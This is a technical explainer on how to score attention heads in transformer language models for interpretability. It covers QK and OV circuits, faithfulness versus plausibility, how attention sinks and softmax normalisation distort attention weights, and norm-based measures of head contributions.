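# Scoring attention heads in transformers for interpretability and faithfulness

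## What an attention head computes and what a score can claim about it

A transformer is the neural-network design behind current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It revises these vectors layer by layer, then uses the result to predict the next token. Only the attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head reads from some token positions and writes a vector to others.

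The original transformer, built for machine translation, had eight heads in each attention layer (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). Current models have far too many heads to look through by eye. Lin and Chanin made more than 36,000 heads from 37 models available for public inspection on the website Neuronpedia (2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

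A scoring method gives each attention head a single number, the head score, meant to express what the head attends to, what it writes or how much it matters. Researchers often name the heads that rank near the top. *Attention heads of large language models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys these named heads, including "memory heads", which retrieve knowledge stored during training, and "single letter heads", which focus on one option of a multiple-choice question. Whether such a name fits depends on what the score measures.

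### One head, step by step

The residual stream at each token position is a running sum of vectors. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every head and layer adds its output to it. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$.

The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. Their usual length is the head dimension $d_h$, which was 64 in the original transformer. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. Dividing it by the square root of the head dimension gives the attention logit:

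$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

(Many papers call this number the "attention score", which is easy to confuse with the score of a whole head.) Softmax then turns the logits for one query into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum stops at position $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not use later ones. A mask sets the logits of later positions to minus infinity, and their weights come out as zero. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, and a fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, brings the result back to the length of the residual stream:

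$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j \qquad\qquad x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + z_i W_O$$

The vector $z_i$ is the head output.

This example follows one head at the last of the three tokens "the cat sat". The head dimension is 4, so the divisor is 2, and the query at "sat" is (2, 0, 2, 0). To save space, the values have two numbers each instead of four.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Attention logit | Attention weight | Value |
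|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |
| sat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The weight on "cat" is $e^2/(e^0+e^2+e^1)$, or 7.39/11.11, which is about 0.67. The head output is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 1.58). Suppose the output matrix copies the first number into slot 1 of a four-number residual stream, the negative of the second into slot 3, and the second into slot 4. The head then adds (0.33, 0, −1.58, 1.58). If the residual stream at "sat" was (1, 1, 1, 0), it becomes (1.33, 1, −0.58, 1.58), plus whatever the other heads in the layer add.

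The divisor keeps dot products from growing just because the vectors have more entries. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push softmax into a region where its gradients are nearly zero. In the example, the undivided products 0, 4 and 2 would have given "cat" a weight of 0.87.

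These equations leave out word order and normalisation. Models encode word order in different ways, some by altering the queries and keys. Modern models also normalise the residual stream before it enters each head. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to fold the normalisation into the neighbouring matrices, which works if you treat its scale as a constant. But the scale changes from input to input, so a careful scoring method uses its value from the actual run.

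### Separate heads, and two circuits in each

In the original description, an attention layer lays its head outputs end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Put that way, the heads look entangled. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut the large matrix into one block per head and point out that the product is just a sum:

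$$[z^1, z^2, \dots, z^H]\, W_O = z^1 W_O^1 + z^2 W_O^2 + \dots + z^H W_O^H$$

All heads in a layer read the same residual stream independently, and their outputs are added together. Subtracting one head's output therefore leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged. It can still affect heads in later layers, because the residual stream they read includes the outputs of earlier heads.

Each head also splits in two. Queries and keys affect the result only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$, and the value and output matrices only through $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$:

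$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} \qquad\qquad z_i W_O = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The first product is the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The second is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given where it reads. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately by imagining that the model runs twice, with every attention weight recorded on the first run and held fixed on the second. In the simplified models they studied, which have only attention layers and no normalisation, everything in the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

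The split between the QK and OV circuits can make a head promote wrong completions. Suppose one head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit raises the logits for "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". Because the OV circuit receives no information about which word is attending, the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this type in the weights of their small models.

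The model computes an output logit for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every head. If the toy head is in the last layer, the unembedding vector for "down" is (0, 0, 0, 1), and we ignore the final normalisation, the head raises the logit of "down" by 1.58, of which 1.33 comes through "cat". With the same attention weights, the head adds nothing to the logit of a word whose unembedding vector is (0, 1, 0, 0).

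### Four claims behind one number

Suppose a scoring method ranks a head first in its model for X, where X might be a name, a grammatical relation or a repeated word. People use this ranking to support at least four claims, and the evidence for each differs.

1. *The head looks at X.* This needs attention weights, measured over many inputs, that fall on X more than its position or frequency would lead one to expect.
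2. *The head writes X.* This needs a measurement on the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, showing that it points towards X.
3. *The model's output depends on the head.* This needs an intervention: someone removes or replaces the head's contribution, and the output changes more than it does when they treat randomly chosen heads the same way.
4. *The head's role is X.* This needs evidence of reading, writing and dependence together, and a check that the description holds across the whole range of text the model handles.

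An attention head can attend strongly to a token yet contribute little to the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) illustrate this in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* with a question whose answer is "Yuki", where the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. Head A puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but writes a vector at right angles to the direction for "Yuki", so its contribution to the answer is about zero. Head B puts a weight of only 0.08 there but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". A method that ranks by attention weight picks Head A. They also found a difference in a real model, Qwen3-8B. Neutralising the 50 heads that scored highest on writing the answer reduced a measure of answer quality from 0.401 to zero, while neutralising 50 heads from the best of the attention-based rankings they compared reduced it only to 0.292.

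A measurement of what a head writes is only an observation. Projecting the written vector onto the answer's direction assumes that later layers leave the vector unchanged. This assumption is safest near the last layer, because later layers may transform or cancel what an earlier head writes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point with a ladder from the theory of causation. Observation supports claims of association, while intervention supports claims that changing one thing changes another under the conditions tested. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one, and they criticise interpretability papers for often describing lower-rung evidence in the language of a higher rung.

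Claims about a head's role need the most evidence. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found heads that a model needs for a task and that reveal which task it is, but whose activations do not transfer the computation to another prompt. Testing a head only on narrow prompts can also miss part of what it does. In *HeadVis*, which describes the viewer that Neuronpedia later adopted, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that a head already known for measuring the width of a line of text also joins the pieces of split words and of years.

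### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reaches its output. A plausible explanation can therefore be unfaithful. Much of the long dispute over attention weights as explanations concerns this distinction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that dispute.

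Novelty heads are a good example of the two differing. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) gave 17 language models a pattern-completion task (after AAABAAA comes B) that people had already done while researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. Among the heads whose outputs best matched the brain recordings, one family, the novelty heads, attended to the odd one out, such as the lone B in AAABAAA. Human gaze shifted towards the same symbols. These similarities do not establish that the model solves the puzzle as a person might, by spotting the exception, or that these heads do the spotting.

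The researchers then tested what happened when they removed heads. Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with 5,120 heads, had an accuracy of 71.5% before any were removed. Zeroing the 800 heads with the most novelty-like attention lowered it to 63.5%, while zeroing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Zeroing 800 heads chosen by their measured effect on the answer lowered it to zero. Averaged over the 17 models, accuracy after removing novelty heads was never more than 0.3 percentage points below accuracy after removing random ones, and was mostly higher, presumably because a random selection includes some heads that the task needs. The novelty heads do attend to the odd symbol, so it is plausible that the model relies on them to find the answer, but on this evidence that explanation is unfaithful.

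An attention pattern that looks like noise can also be meaningful. Screening heads for sensible-looking patterns would have excluded one that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. It attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at that "a". The head under study tends to link a place with another that does not belong with it. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

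Human judgement therefore cannot test faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with an explanation does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides. They also argue for assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch.

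### Why score heads one at a time

Averaging the attention weights of all the heads gives one map that is simpler to study, but it obscures the differences between heads. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer several heads so that the model could attend to different kinds of information at different positions at once, which is harder with a single head because it averages them together. Averaging across heads brings back the same problem. If one head out of 64 puts a weight of 0.9 on a token and the rest put 0.01 there, the mean is 0.024, which barely shows that one head attended strongly to the token.

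Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, give an idea of how much this matters in practice. They ranked passages of a long text by how much attention the words of a question paid to each. On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, they used 32 selected heads of Llama-3.1-70B, under 1% of its heads, and recovered 77.5% of the relevant passages among the top five. An earlier method that uses every head recovered 45.6%. The gap was smaller in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, at 85.6% with selected heads and 78.2% with all of them. The comparison somewhat favours selection, since they chose their heads using labelled examples.

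Heads that are scored individually may still act together. Quirke found one dominant head behind arithmetic in a Qwen model, but five heads together produced the effect for questions about digits in a Llama model. In Qwen3-8B, only two of Gema and colleagues' ten top-scoring heads were also among the ten that mattered most when they intervened on heads individually. They advise reading their top-ranked heads as jointly carrying out retrieval, since the ranking does not show that any one of them is indispensable.

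## How softmax normalisation distorts attention weights

For a single query in a single head, softmax preserves the order of the attention logits, so the key with the largest logit also gets the largest attention weight. Comparisons between queries, heads or texts are less reliable, and most head scores average over many of these. Softmax makes the weights for each query sum to one, so a key's weight can rise or fall when only the other keys' logits change.

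### Lost magnitude

The head in the earlier example had logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "sat" and "the", which gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same weights. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_m e^{s_m + c}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

So a query that matches every key weakly and a query that matches every key strongly can produce the same row of weights. A number that does keep the overall level is the log-sum-exp of the logits, the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

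$$\mathrm{lse}(s) = \log \sum_m e^{s_m}$$

It is 2.41 for the first set of logits and 12.41 for the second.

The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, does not always matter to the model. Adding one fixed vector to every key shifts all the logits for a query equally and leaves the head's output unchanged. The level matters when there is another key whose logit does not shift with the rest, and most language models have such a key.

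### Attention sinks

Suppose the text opens with a start marker, as it does in many models, and that the marker's logit is 6.

| Token | Attention logit | Weight without the marker | Weight with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 6 | – | 0.973 |
| cat | 2 | 0.67 | 0.018 |
| sat | 1 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| the | 0 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The three words now share less than 3% of the weight. If the marker's value vector is zero, the head's output shrinks from (0.33, 1.58) to (0.01, 0.04). An analyst who drops the marker and rescales the other weights to sum to one gets 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 back. A plot of these rescaled weights shows the head attending mostly to "cat", even though its output is close to zero.

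A token like this marker is an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. Sinks also form on punctuation, on separator markers in older models such as BERT, and on patches of plain background in image models. Su and colleagues consider the essential property of a sink to be the mismatch between the weight it receives and the little information it carries, so a large weight alone does not make a token a sink. The usual explanation for sinks is that the weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no key is relevant to a query.

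The share of attention that goes to sinks varies widely between a model's layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measured it in small softmax models with eight attention layers. The first position took 31.6% of the weight on average and 63.3% in the worst layer. The same paper cites 46.7% and 83% for a model with 15 billion parameters. Adding a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink attention's output, lowered the small models' figures only to 26.1% and 49.0%.

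### A sink acts as a gate

Some models have a sink built in. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, add a learned constant to the softmax denominator. It acts as an extra slot with no token and no value vector behind it, and the weights on the real tokens can then total less than one. If the slot's logit is $b$, the weight on key $j$ becomes

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m} + e^{b}}$$

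The sum in the denominator equals $e^{\mathrm{lse}(s)}$. Dividing the top and bottom by it gives

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{a_j}{1 + e^{\,b - \mathrm{lse}(s)}} = a_j \cdot \sigma\big(\mathrm{lse}(s) - b\big)$$

where $a_j$ is the ordinary softmax weight and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, prove this identity. A learned sink is therefore the same thing as standard softmax followed by a gate, which opens when the log-sum-exp of the logits exceeds the sink's logit.

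The same algebra applies when the sink is a real token, with the sink's logit for that query replacing $b$ and the log-sum-exp taken over all the other keys. The only difference is that a real token has a value vector, which contributes to the head output unless its norm is very small.

In the example, the gate is $\sigma(2.41 - 6)$, or 0.027. With logits of 12, 11 and 10 and the same sink, it is $\sigma(12.41 - 6)$, or 0.998. The renormalised weights are identical in the two cases, but the gate is almost shut in the first and almost fully open in the second. Softmax over the ordinary keys discards the overall magnitude of their logits, but when a sink is present, that magnitude determines how much the head writes.

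### Why softmax models form sinks

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves the sum-to-one explanation for one task. Each sequence starts with a fixed marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker, and everywhere else it must output zero. The task imitates heads that other researchers had found in real models, such as one in Google's Gemma 7B that acts on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

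The theorem applies to a model with a single softmax attention layer. As the model's worst-case error goes to zero, the weight on the marker goes to one at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a nearly perfect model leaves noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at some position where it should output zero. The value vectors of those tokens must then be close to zero for the output to be close to zero. They cannot instead cancel each other out, because the output must also be zero on shorter stretches of the same text. But at the trigger the model has to output the average of tokens like these, which it cannot recover from value vectors that are all nearly zero.

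A second, weaker theorem covers models with several layers. At least one layer must have a sink at some position, but the theorem does not identify which layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer put almost no weight on the marker, while other heads formed strong sinks.

As a control, Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU attention. This sets negative logits to zero, leaves positive ones unchanged and divides only by the number of positions, so every weight in a row can be zero. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no weight on the marker. In tests on 1,000 sequences of 16 tokens, the trained softmax model put almost all its weight on the marker wherever it had to output zero, while the trained ReLU model put almost none there and was comparably accurate. The proof also extends to other ways of normalising, as long as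 the weights total at least some fixed positive amount and an extra key never raises the weight on the others, so the forced total rather than the exponential causes the weight on the marker.

This proof covers one synthetic task, and a sink in a real model may have another origin. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) argue in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* that training itself drives softmax weights towards a single token, even when spreading them out would work as well. They studied a simplified head in which a trainable value matrix is multiplied by the softmax of trainable logits. During training, a logit rises if its value vector is more useful than the weighted average of all the value vectors, and falls if it is less useful. A key that starts slightly ahead gains weight, which brings larger updates to its value vector and increases its lead. They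 prove that one key ends up with all the weight under the loss used in classification. Under squared-error regression, the drift generally stops partway. They did not see the effect with sigmoid or ReLU, which treat each logit separately and so don't compare value vectors with an average.

To check this in large models, Varre and colleagues compared two language models with 7 billion parameters, one using softmax and the other an unnormalised sigmoid, trained with matching settings and computing budgets. They ran both on random text and recorded, for each head, the average share of the total weight that fell on the token with the largest logit. This share was much higher in the softmax heads. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but they note that earlier work on models with 1 billion parameters found similar behaviour.

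The two explanations differ on whether sinks are avoidable. In Ran-Milo's task, every softmax solution has a sink. Varre and colleagues describe cases where solutions without a sink exist but training does not find them. For example, a head could add the same constant vector at every position by spreading its weight evenly. Both results can be right because they concern different tasks. Someone who finds a sink in a pretrained model cannot tell from the weights alone which explanation applies.

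Varre and colleagues' result also makes ordinary concentrated attention harder to interpret, because a weight of 0.9 on one token does not establish that the token was more informative than its neighbours. In one of their experiments, every token in a text revealed the correct label, so a classifier could have used any of them. A softmax model with one layer and one head still relied on a few tokens, and changing a single token could easily reverse its prediction. The effect faded as they added heads and layers.

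A low softmax weight is also ambiguous, because the token may match the query weakly, or match it well but have a stronger competitor. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) compares softmax and sigmoid attention in models trained on gene activity in single cells. Under softmax, strong attention to one gene leaves less for the others, even if several matter at once. The two versions predicted hidden genes equally well, but the sigmoid version's internal representations separated cell types better. For instance, the measured distance between mesenchymal and neural cells was 0.366 with sigmoid and 0.254 with softmax. The paper explains this gap by competition between genes, though the comparison does not isolate that effect.

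### Longer texts dilute every weight

If one key has a logit of 5 and 99 others have logits of 0, the first key gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 99)$, or 0.60. With 9,999 others, it gets 0.015, even though it matches the query just as well. To keep a weight of 0.60 in the longer text, its logit would have to rise to 9.6.

Gollapudi and colleagues trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and identify the one that answers a query. On web-search questions, its accuracy was 95.8% with 500 documents and 0.2% with 10,000, or roughly a million tokens. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the heads that carry the retrieval signal gave the correct document 0.82 of their attention weight with 500 documents and 0.002 with 10,000. The correct document's share of the layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, but the output shrank by only about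 36% because content from wrong documents replaced content from the correct one.

Dilution explains only part of the collapse. The weight on a set of keys $G$ is a sigmoid of the difference between two log-sum-exps:

$$\sum_{j \in G} a_j = \sigma\big(\mathrm{lse}_{G} - \mathrm{lse}_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The log odds in the brackets fell by 7.94 between the smallest and largest collections. Making the collection 20 times larger would by itself lower them by log 20, or 3.00. The other 4.94 came from the correct document's logits falling relative to those of other documents, which means the QK circuit had become worse at separating the correct document from the others. A plot of attention weights would not distinguish this from dilution by the larger collection.

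With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads gave the correct document its highest logit for 33% of queries, while the model identified it for 18.8%. The 33% figure overstates what anyone could recover, since picking the right head for each query requires knowing the answer. Six other heads in the layer acted as sinks and gave the correct document about the same weight as any other, whatever the size of the collection. Gollapudi and colleagues left these heads out of the measurements because including them would have hidden most of the collapse.

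They also tried two changes to softmax. One multiplies the logits by a learned constant times $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents, so that the gap between a good match and the rest widens as the collection grows. This raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 16.5%, even though the weight on the correct document reached only 0.019. The other, training with a learned sink, raised accuracy only to 2.5%. A sink can do little here because, by the gate identity, it scales the weights on right and wrong documents by the same factor.

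### Self-repair inside softmax

The sum-to-one rule also makes it harder to measure how much a logit matters. When a logit is removed to see whether the output changes, softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining keys. If their value vectors contain the same information as the removed key's, the output hardly changes. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a form of self-repair within a single head, unlike the better-known kind in which later backup heads compensate.

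Their example has three keys with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and scalar values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head output is 1. Removing the first key's logit changes the weights to 0, 1 and 0, but the output is still 1. Removing only the second key's logit also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third key, and the output drops to 0. Testing one key at a time therefore makes the first two keys appear irrelevant, even though they jointly determine the output.

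Gradients have the same blind spot. A gradient measures how fast the model's output $y$ changes with a very small change in a logit. Let $g_j$ be the rate at which $y$ rises with the weight on key $j$, which is the dot product of the value vector $v_j$ with the gradient of $y$ at the head output. Raising the logit $s_j$ raises $a_j$ at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_k$ at the rate $a_j a_k$. Adding up these effects gives

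$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k \neq j} a_j a_k\, g_k = a_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k\Big)$$

The bracket subtracts the weighted average of $g$ from key $j$'s value of $g$. In the example, if $y$ is the head output, $g$ is (1, 1, 0) and the weighted average is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The first two gradients are 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the third is zero because its weight is zero. The terms cancel in the same way whenever all the keys with substantial weight have the same effect on the output per unit of weight. Earlier heads and other upstream components that helped produce those logits then get almost no credit through the QK circuit.

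Edin and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by removing the two largest logits for a query, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking task, removing both together typically had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate removals. They estimated the effects from the attention layer's weights and gradients, without running the rest of the model, so compensation in later layers could not have produced the difference.

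Their fix leaves the model's forward pass unchanged. To compute gradients, they recalculate the softmax with its logits divided by a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights. For logits of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values as before, the ordinary weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the formula gives each of the first two keys a gradient of 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the gradient rises to 0.030. It rises because the third key, whose value differs, now has more weight, so the terms cancel less completely. If the third key's value were also 1, the gradients would be zero at either temperature.

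The full method, GIM, adds two further changes to the gradient calculation. It treats the scale of the model's normalisation layers as a constant, and it divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two quantities together. Edin and colleagues tested it on seven models and six datasets by cumulatively removing the highest-ranked input tokens and measuring how far the output fell. On the fact-checking task with Llama-3.2 1B, the average fall was 0.62 of the original output, compared with 0.39 for a standard gradient method and 0.60 for AttnLRP, the strongest alternative. GIM had the best results in most combinations of model and dataset, but with Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the same task the average fall was 0.51 for GIM and 0.61 for AttnLRP.

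The evidence for the temperature change is weaker than for GIM as a whole. The other two changes already improved the results substantially in every model. Adding the temperature change improved them further in most models, but sometimes worsened them in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than in the other models. Edin and colleagues could not explain this exception. They also acknowledge that a higher temperature alters gradients in several ways, so the improvement may not come from undoing self-repair.

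Whether redundant keys deserve credit depends partly on how credit is defined. Edin and colleagues compare them to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Both soldiers are responsible, even though the prisoner would still have died if only one had fired. They would give no credit to a key that contributes only after another is removed. This definition suits an audit of what produced the output on a given run. If the aim is instead to predict the effect of removing a single redundant key, the ordinary removal test already gives the right answer, which is that nothing changes.

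### Does softmax mix signals across heads?

Normalisation may also influence what heads learn. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a model in which one token in each sequence carries a signal and the rest are noise. The signal is a combination of a few hidden directions. Several heads are trained to extract the token, and the model averages their outputs. The softmax heads learned mixtures of these directions rather than one direction each. With three directions and eight heads, the heads spread over the eight combinations of plus and minus signs. If the directions have equal strength, each such head has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.58 with each of the three, so an auditor who scores it against one direction at a time would find it moderately related to all of them.

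In this model, a head that does not match the current sequence still has weights that sum to one, so it adds noise to the average. A fixed multiplier for each head cannot solve this, because the heads that should be quiet change from input to input. Sagitova and colleagues tried two alternatives. Softmax-1 adds a term to the denominator, like the learned sink above, which lets a head switch off. It reduced the error when the signal could point in opposite directions, but its heads still learned mixtures. Bayes-softmax divides by a total taken over all the heads, so heads with strong matches take weight from heads with weak ones. Its heads tended to learn single directions. A test with images of handwritten digits gave a similar result. With ten heads, standard softmax blended digits in every head, while Bayes-softmax produced a recognisable digit in each.

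The model has one attention layer and no output matrices, which could separate relevant from irrelevant information in a real transformer. Sagitova and colleagues also point out that redundant heads do almost no harm in a different theoretical setting, where attention learns regression from examples in its context. Their result is a reason to suspect that softmax is the cause when a head responds to several features, but it does not establish this for any particular language model.

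*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention* (Fasina, Pohle and colleagues, 2025) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that attention is invariant to softmax once the heads are suitably organised. The method reorders the rows and columns of a head's attention matrix until neighbouring entries vary smoothly, a condition called mixed Hölder regularity, and then splits the matrix into coarse and fine detail. Softmax drops out of the main terms under the further assumption that the model's loss falls as the contrasts between neighbouring blocks grow without limit.

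These assumptions are demanding. Fasina and colleagues acknowledge that the reordering destroys the head's original structure and that the organised and original matrices are equivalent only up to large constants. In their illustration, which uses one head from a language model and one from an image model, softmax flattens some entries that their approximation preserves. A more basic problem is that the proof sets the first and second derivatives of softmax to $e^0 = 1$, which are the derivatives of the exponential alone. The derivative of a softmax weight with respect to its own logit is $a(1-a)$, which never exceeds 0.25. The proof therefore gives an auditor no reason to ignore the distortions described here, because it leaves out the division by the total that causes all of them.

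### What an auditor can record instead

Four cases with the same three ordinary keys show what the main alternatives keep and lose.

| Logits of the ordinary keys | Sink logit | Largest ordinary logit | Log-sum-exp of ordinary keys | Largest renormalised weight | Sink weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | no sink | 2 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 2 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 0.973 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 6 | 12 | 12.41 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
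| 12, 11, 10 | 16 | 12 | 12.41 | 0.67 | 0.973 |

*Logits* measure how well a query matches each key independently of the other keys, so adding keys does not dilute them. However, their level means little without a reference point. The heads in the second and fourth rows behave identically, yet their logits differ by 10. Averaging raw logits across heads therefore gives extra influence to heads whose logits happen to be large. Subtracting the sink's logit for the same query removes the arbitrary constant.

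*Log-sum-exp* condenses a row of logits into one number that measures the overall strength of the match. Like the logits, it has an arbitrary zero point, and it does not identify the keys responsible. It also grows with the length of the text. For example, 10,000 keys with logits of 0 have a log-sum-exp of 9.21, the same as a single key with a logit of 9.21. Subtracting the sink's logit from it gives the gate, which is the part that affects how much the head writes.

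*Renormalised weights* show how a head divides its attention among ordinary tokens. They are the same in all four rows, so they cannot distinguish a working head from an idle one. Averaging them over many queries gives those on which the head is nearly off as much weight as those on which it is fully on. Longer texts still dilute them, so comparisons need texts of similar length or a correction like the one Gollapudi and colleagues made with log 20.

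Reporting the *sink weight* separately preserves the information that renormalising the weights removes. By the gate identity, multiplying the renormalised weights by one minus the sink weight restores the original row exactly. The two together still don't give the absolute level of the logits or show whether keys are redundant. To detect redundancy, the auditor has to remove the top keys together as well as separately.

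Reporting sink weight also requires deciding which tokens are sinks. Su and colleagues describe a test that adds up the weight each token receives from all queries and flags tokens whose totals are far above the average, for example 1,000 times the average. Each query's weights sum to one, so the average total is one, and no token's total can exceed the number of queries. At that threshold, the test cannot detect a sink in any text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. A lower threshold will flag some tokens that receive heavy attention because they are informative, so the auditor also needs evidence about what each flagged token contributes.

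## Choosing what to measure: weights, value vectors or head outputs

An attention weight multiplies a value vector, so a token's contribution to the head output depends on both. For example, a token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long.

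### Multiplying the weight by the length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product, after multiplying each value vector by the output matrix:

$$z_i W_O = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j \qquad\text{where}\qquad \tilde v_j = v_j W_O$$

The transformed vector $\tilde v_j$ is what the head would output if token $j$ had all the attention weight. Norm-based analysis scores each token by $a_{ij}\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert$, the norm (length) of its term in the sum that makes up the head's output.

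Kobayashi and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older Google model with 144 heads that attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They gave it 992 two-paragraph passages from Wikipedia, with a separator marker after each paragraph. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads attend heavily to the separators, but that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. These researchers guessed that a head attends to a separator as a way of doing nothing.

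The norms support that guess. Separators had large weights but short transformed vectors, so they contributed little. The rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, so the two tend to cancel out. For ordinary words it was −0.06, so weight and length were nearly unrelated.

BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rarer a word was in the training data, the longer its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while its average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06). So when a head attends equally to "the" and to a rare name, the name usually contributes more.

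To check attention weights and norms against human judgement, Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models and used attention to match each English word with its German counterpart. Matching by attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and matching by norm gave 25.0%. The error rate of fast_align, a program built for word matching, was 28.4%.

These figures come from matching each English word at the step where the model reads it as input. The layer with the largest norms also had the lowest error rate. When each word was instead matched at the step where the model produces it, the layer with the largest norms had an error rate of 83.0%, against 41.4% in the best layer. Large norms identified a layer that passes on a lot, but not whether it was matching the word being read or the word being produced.

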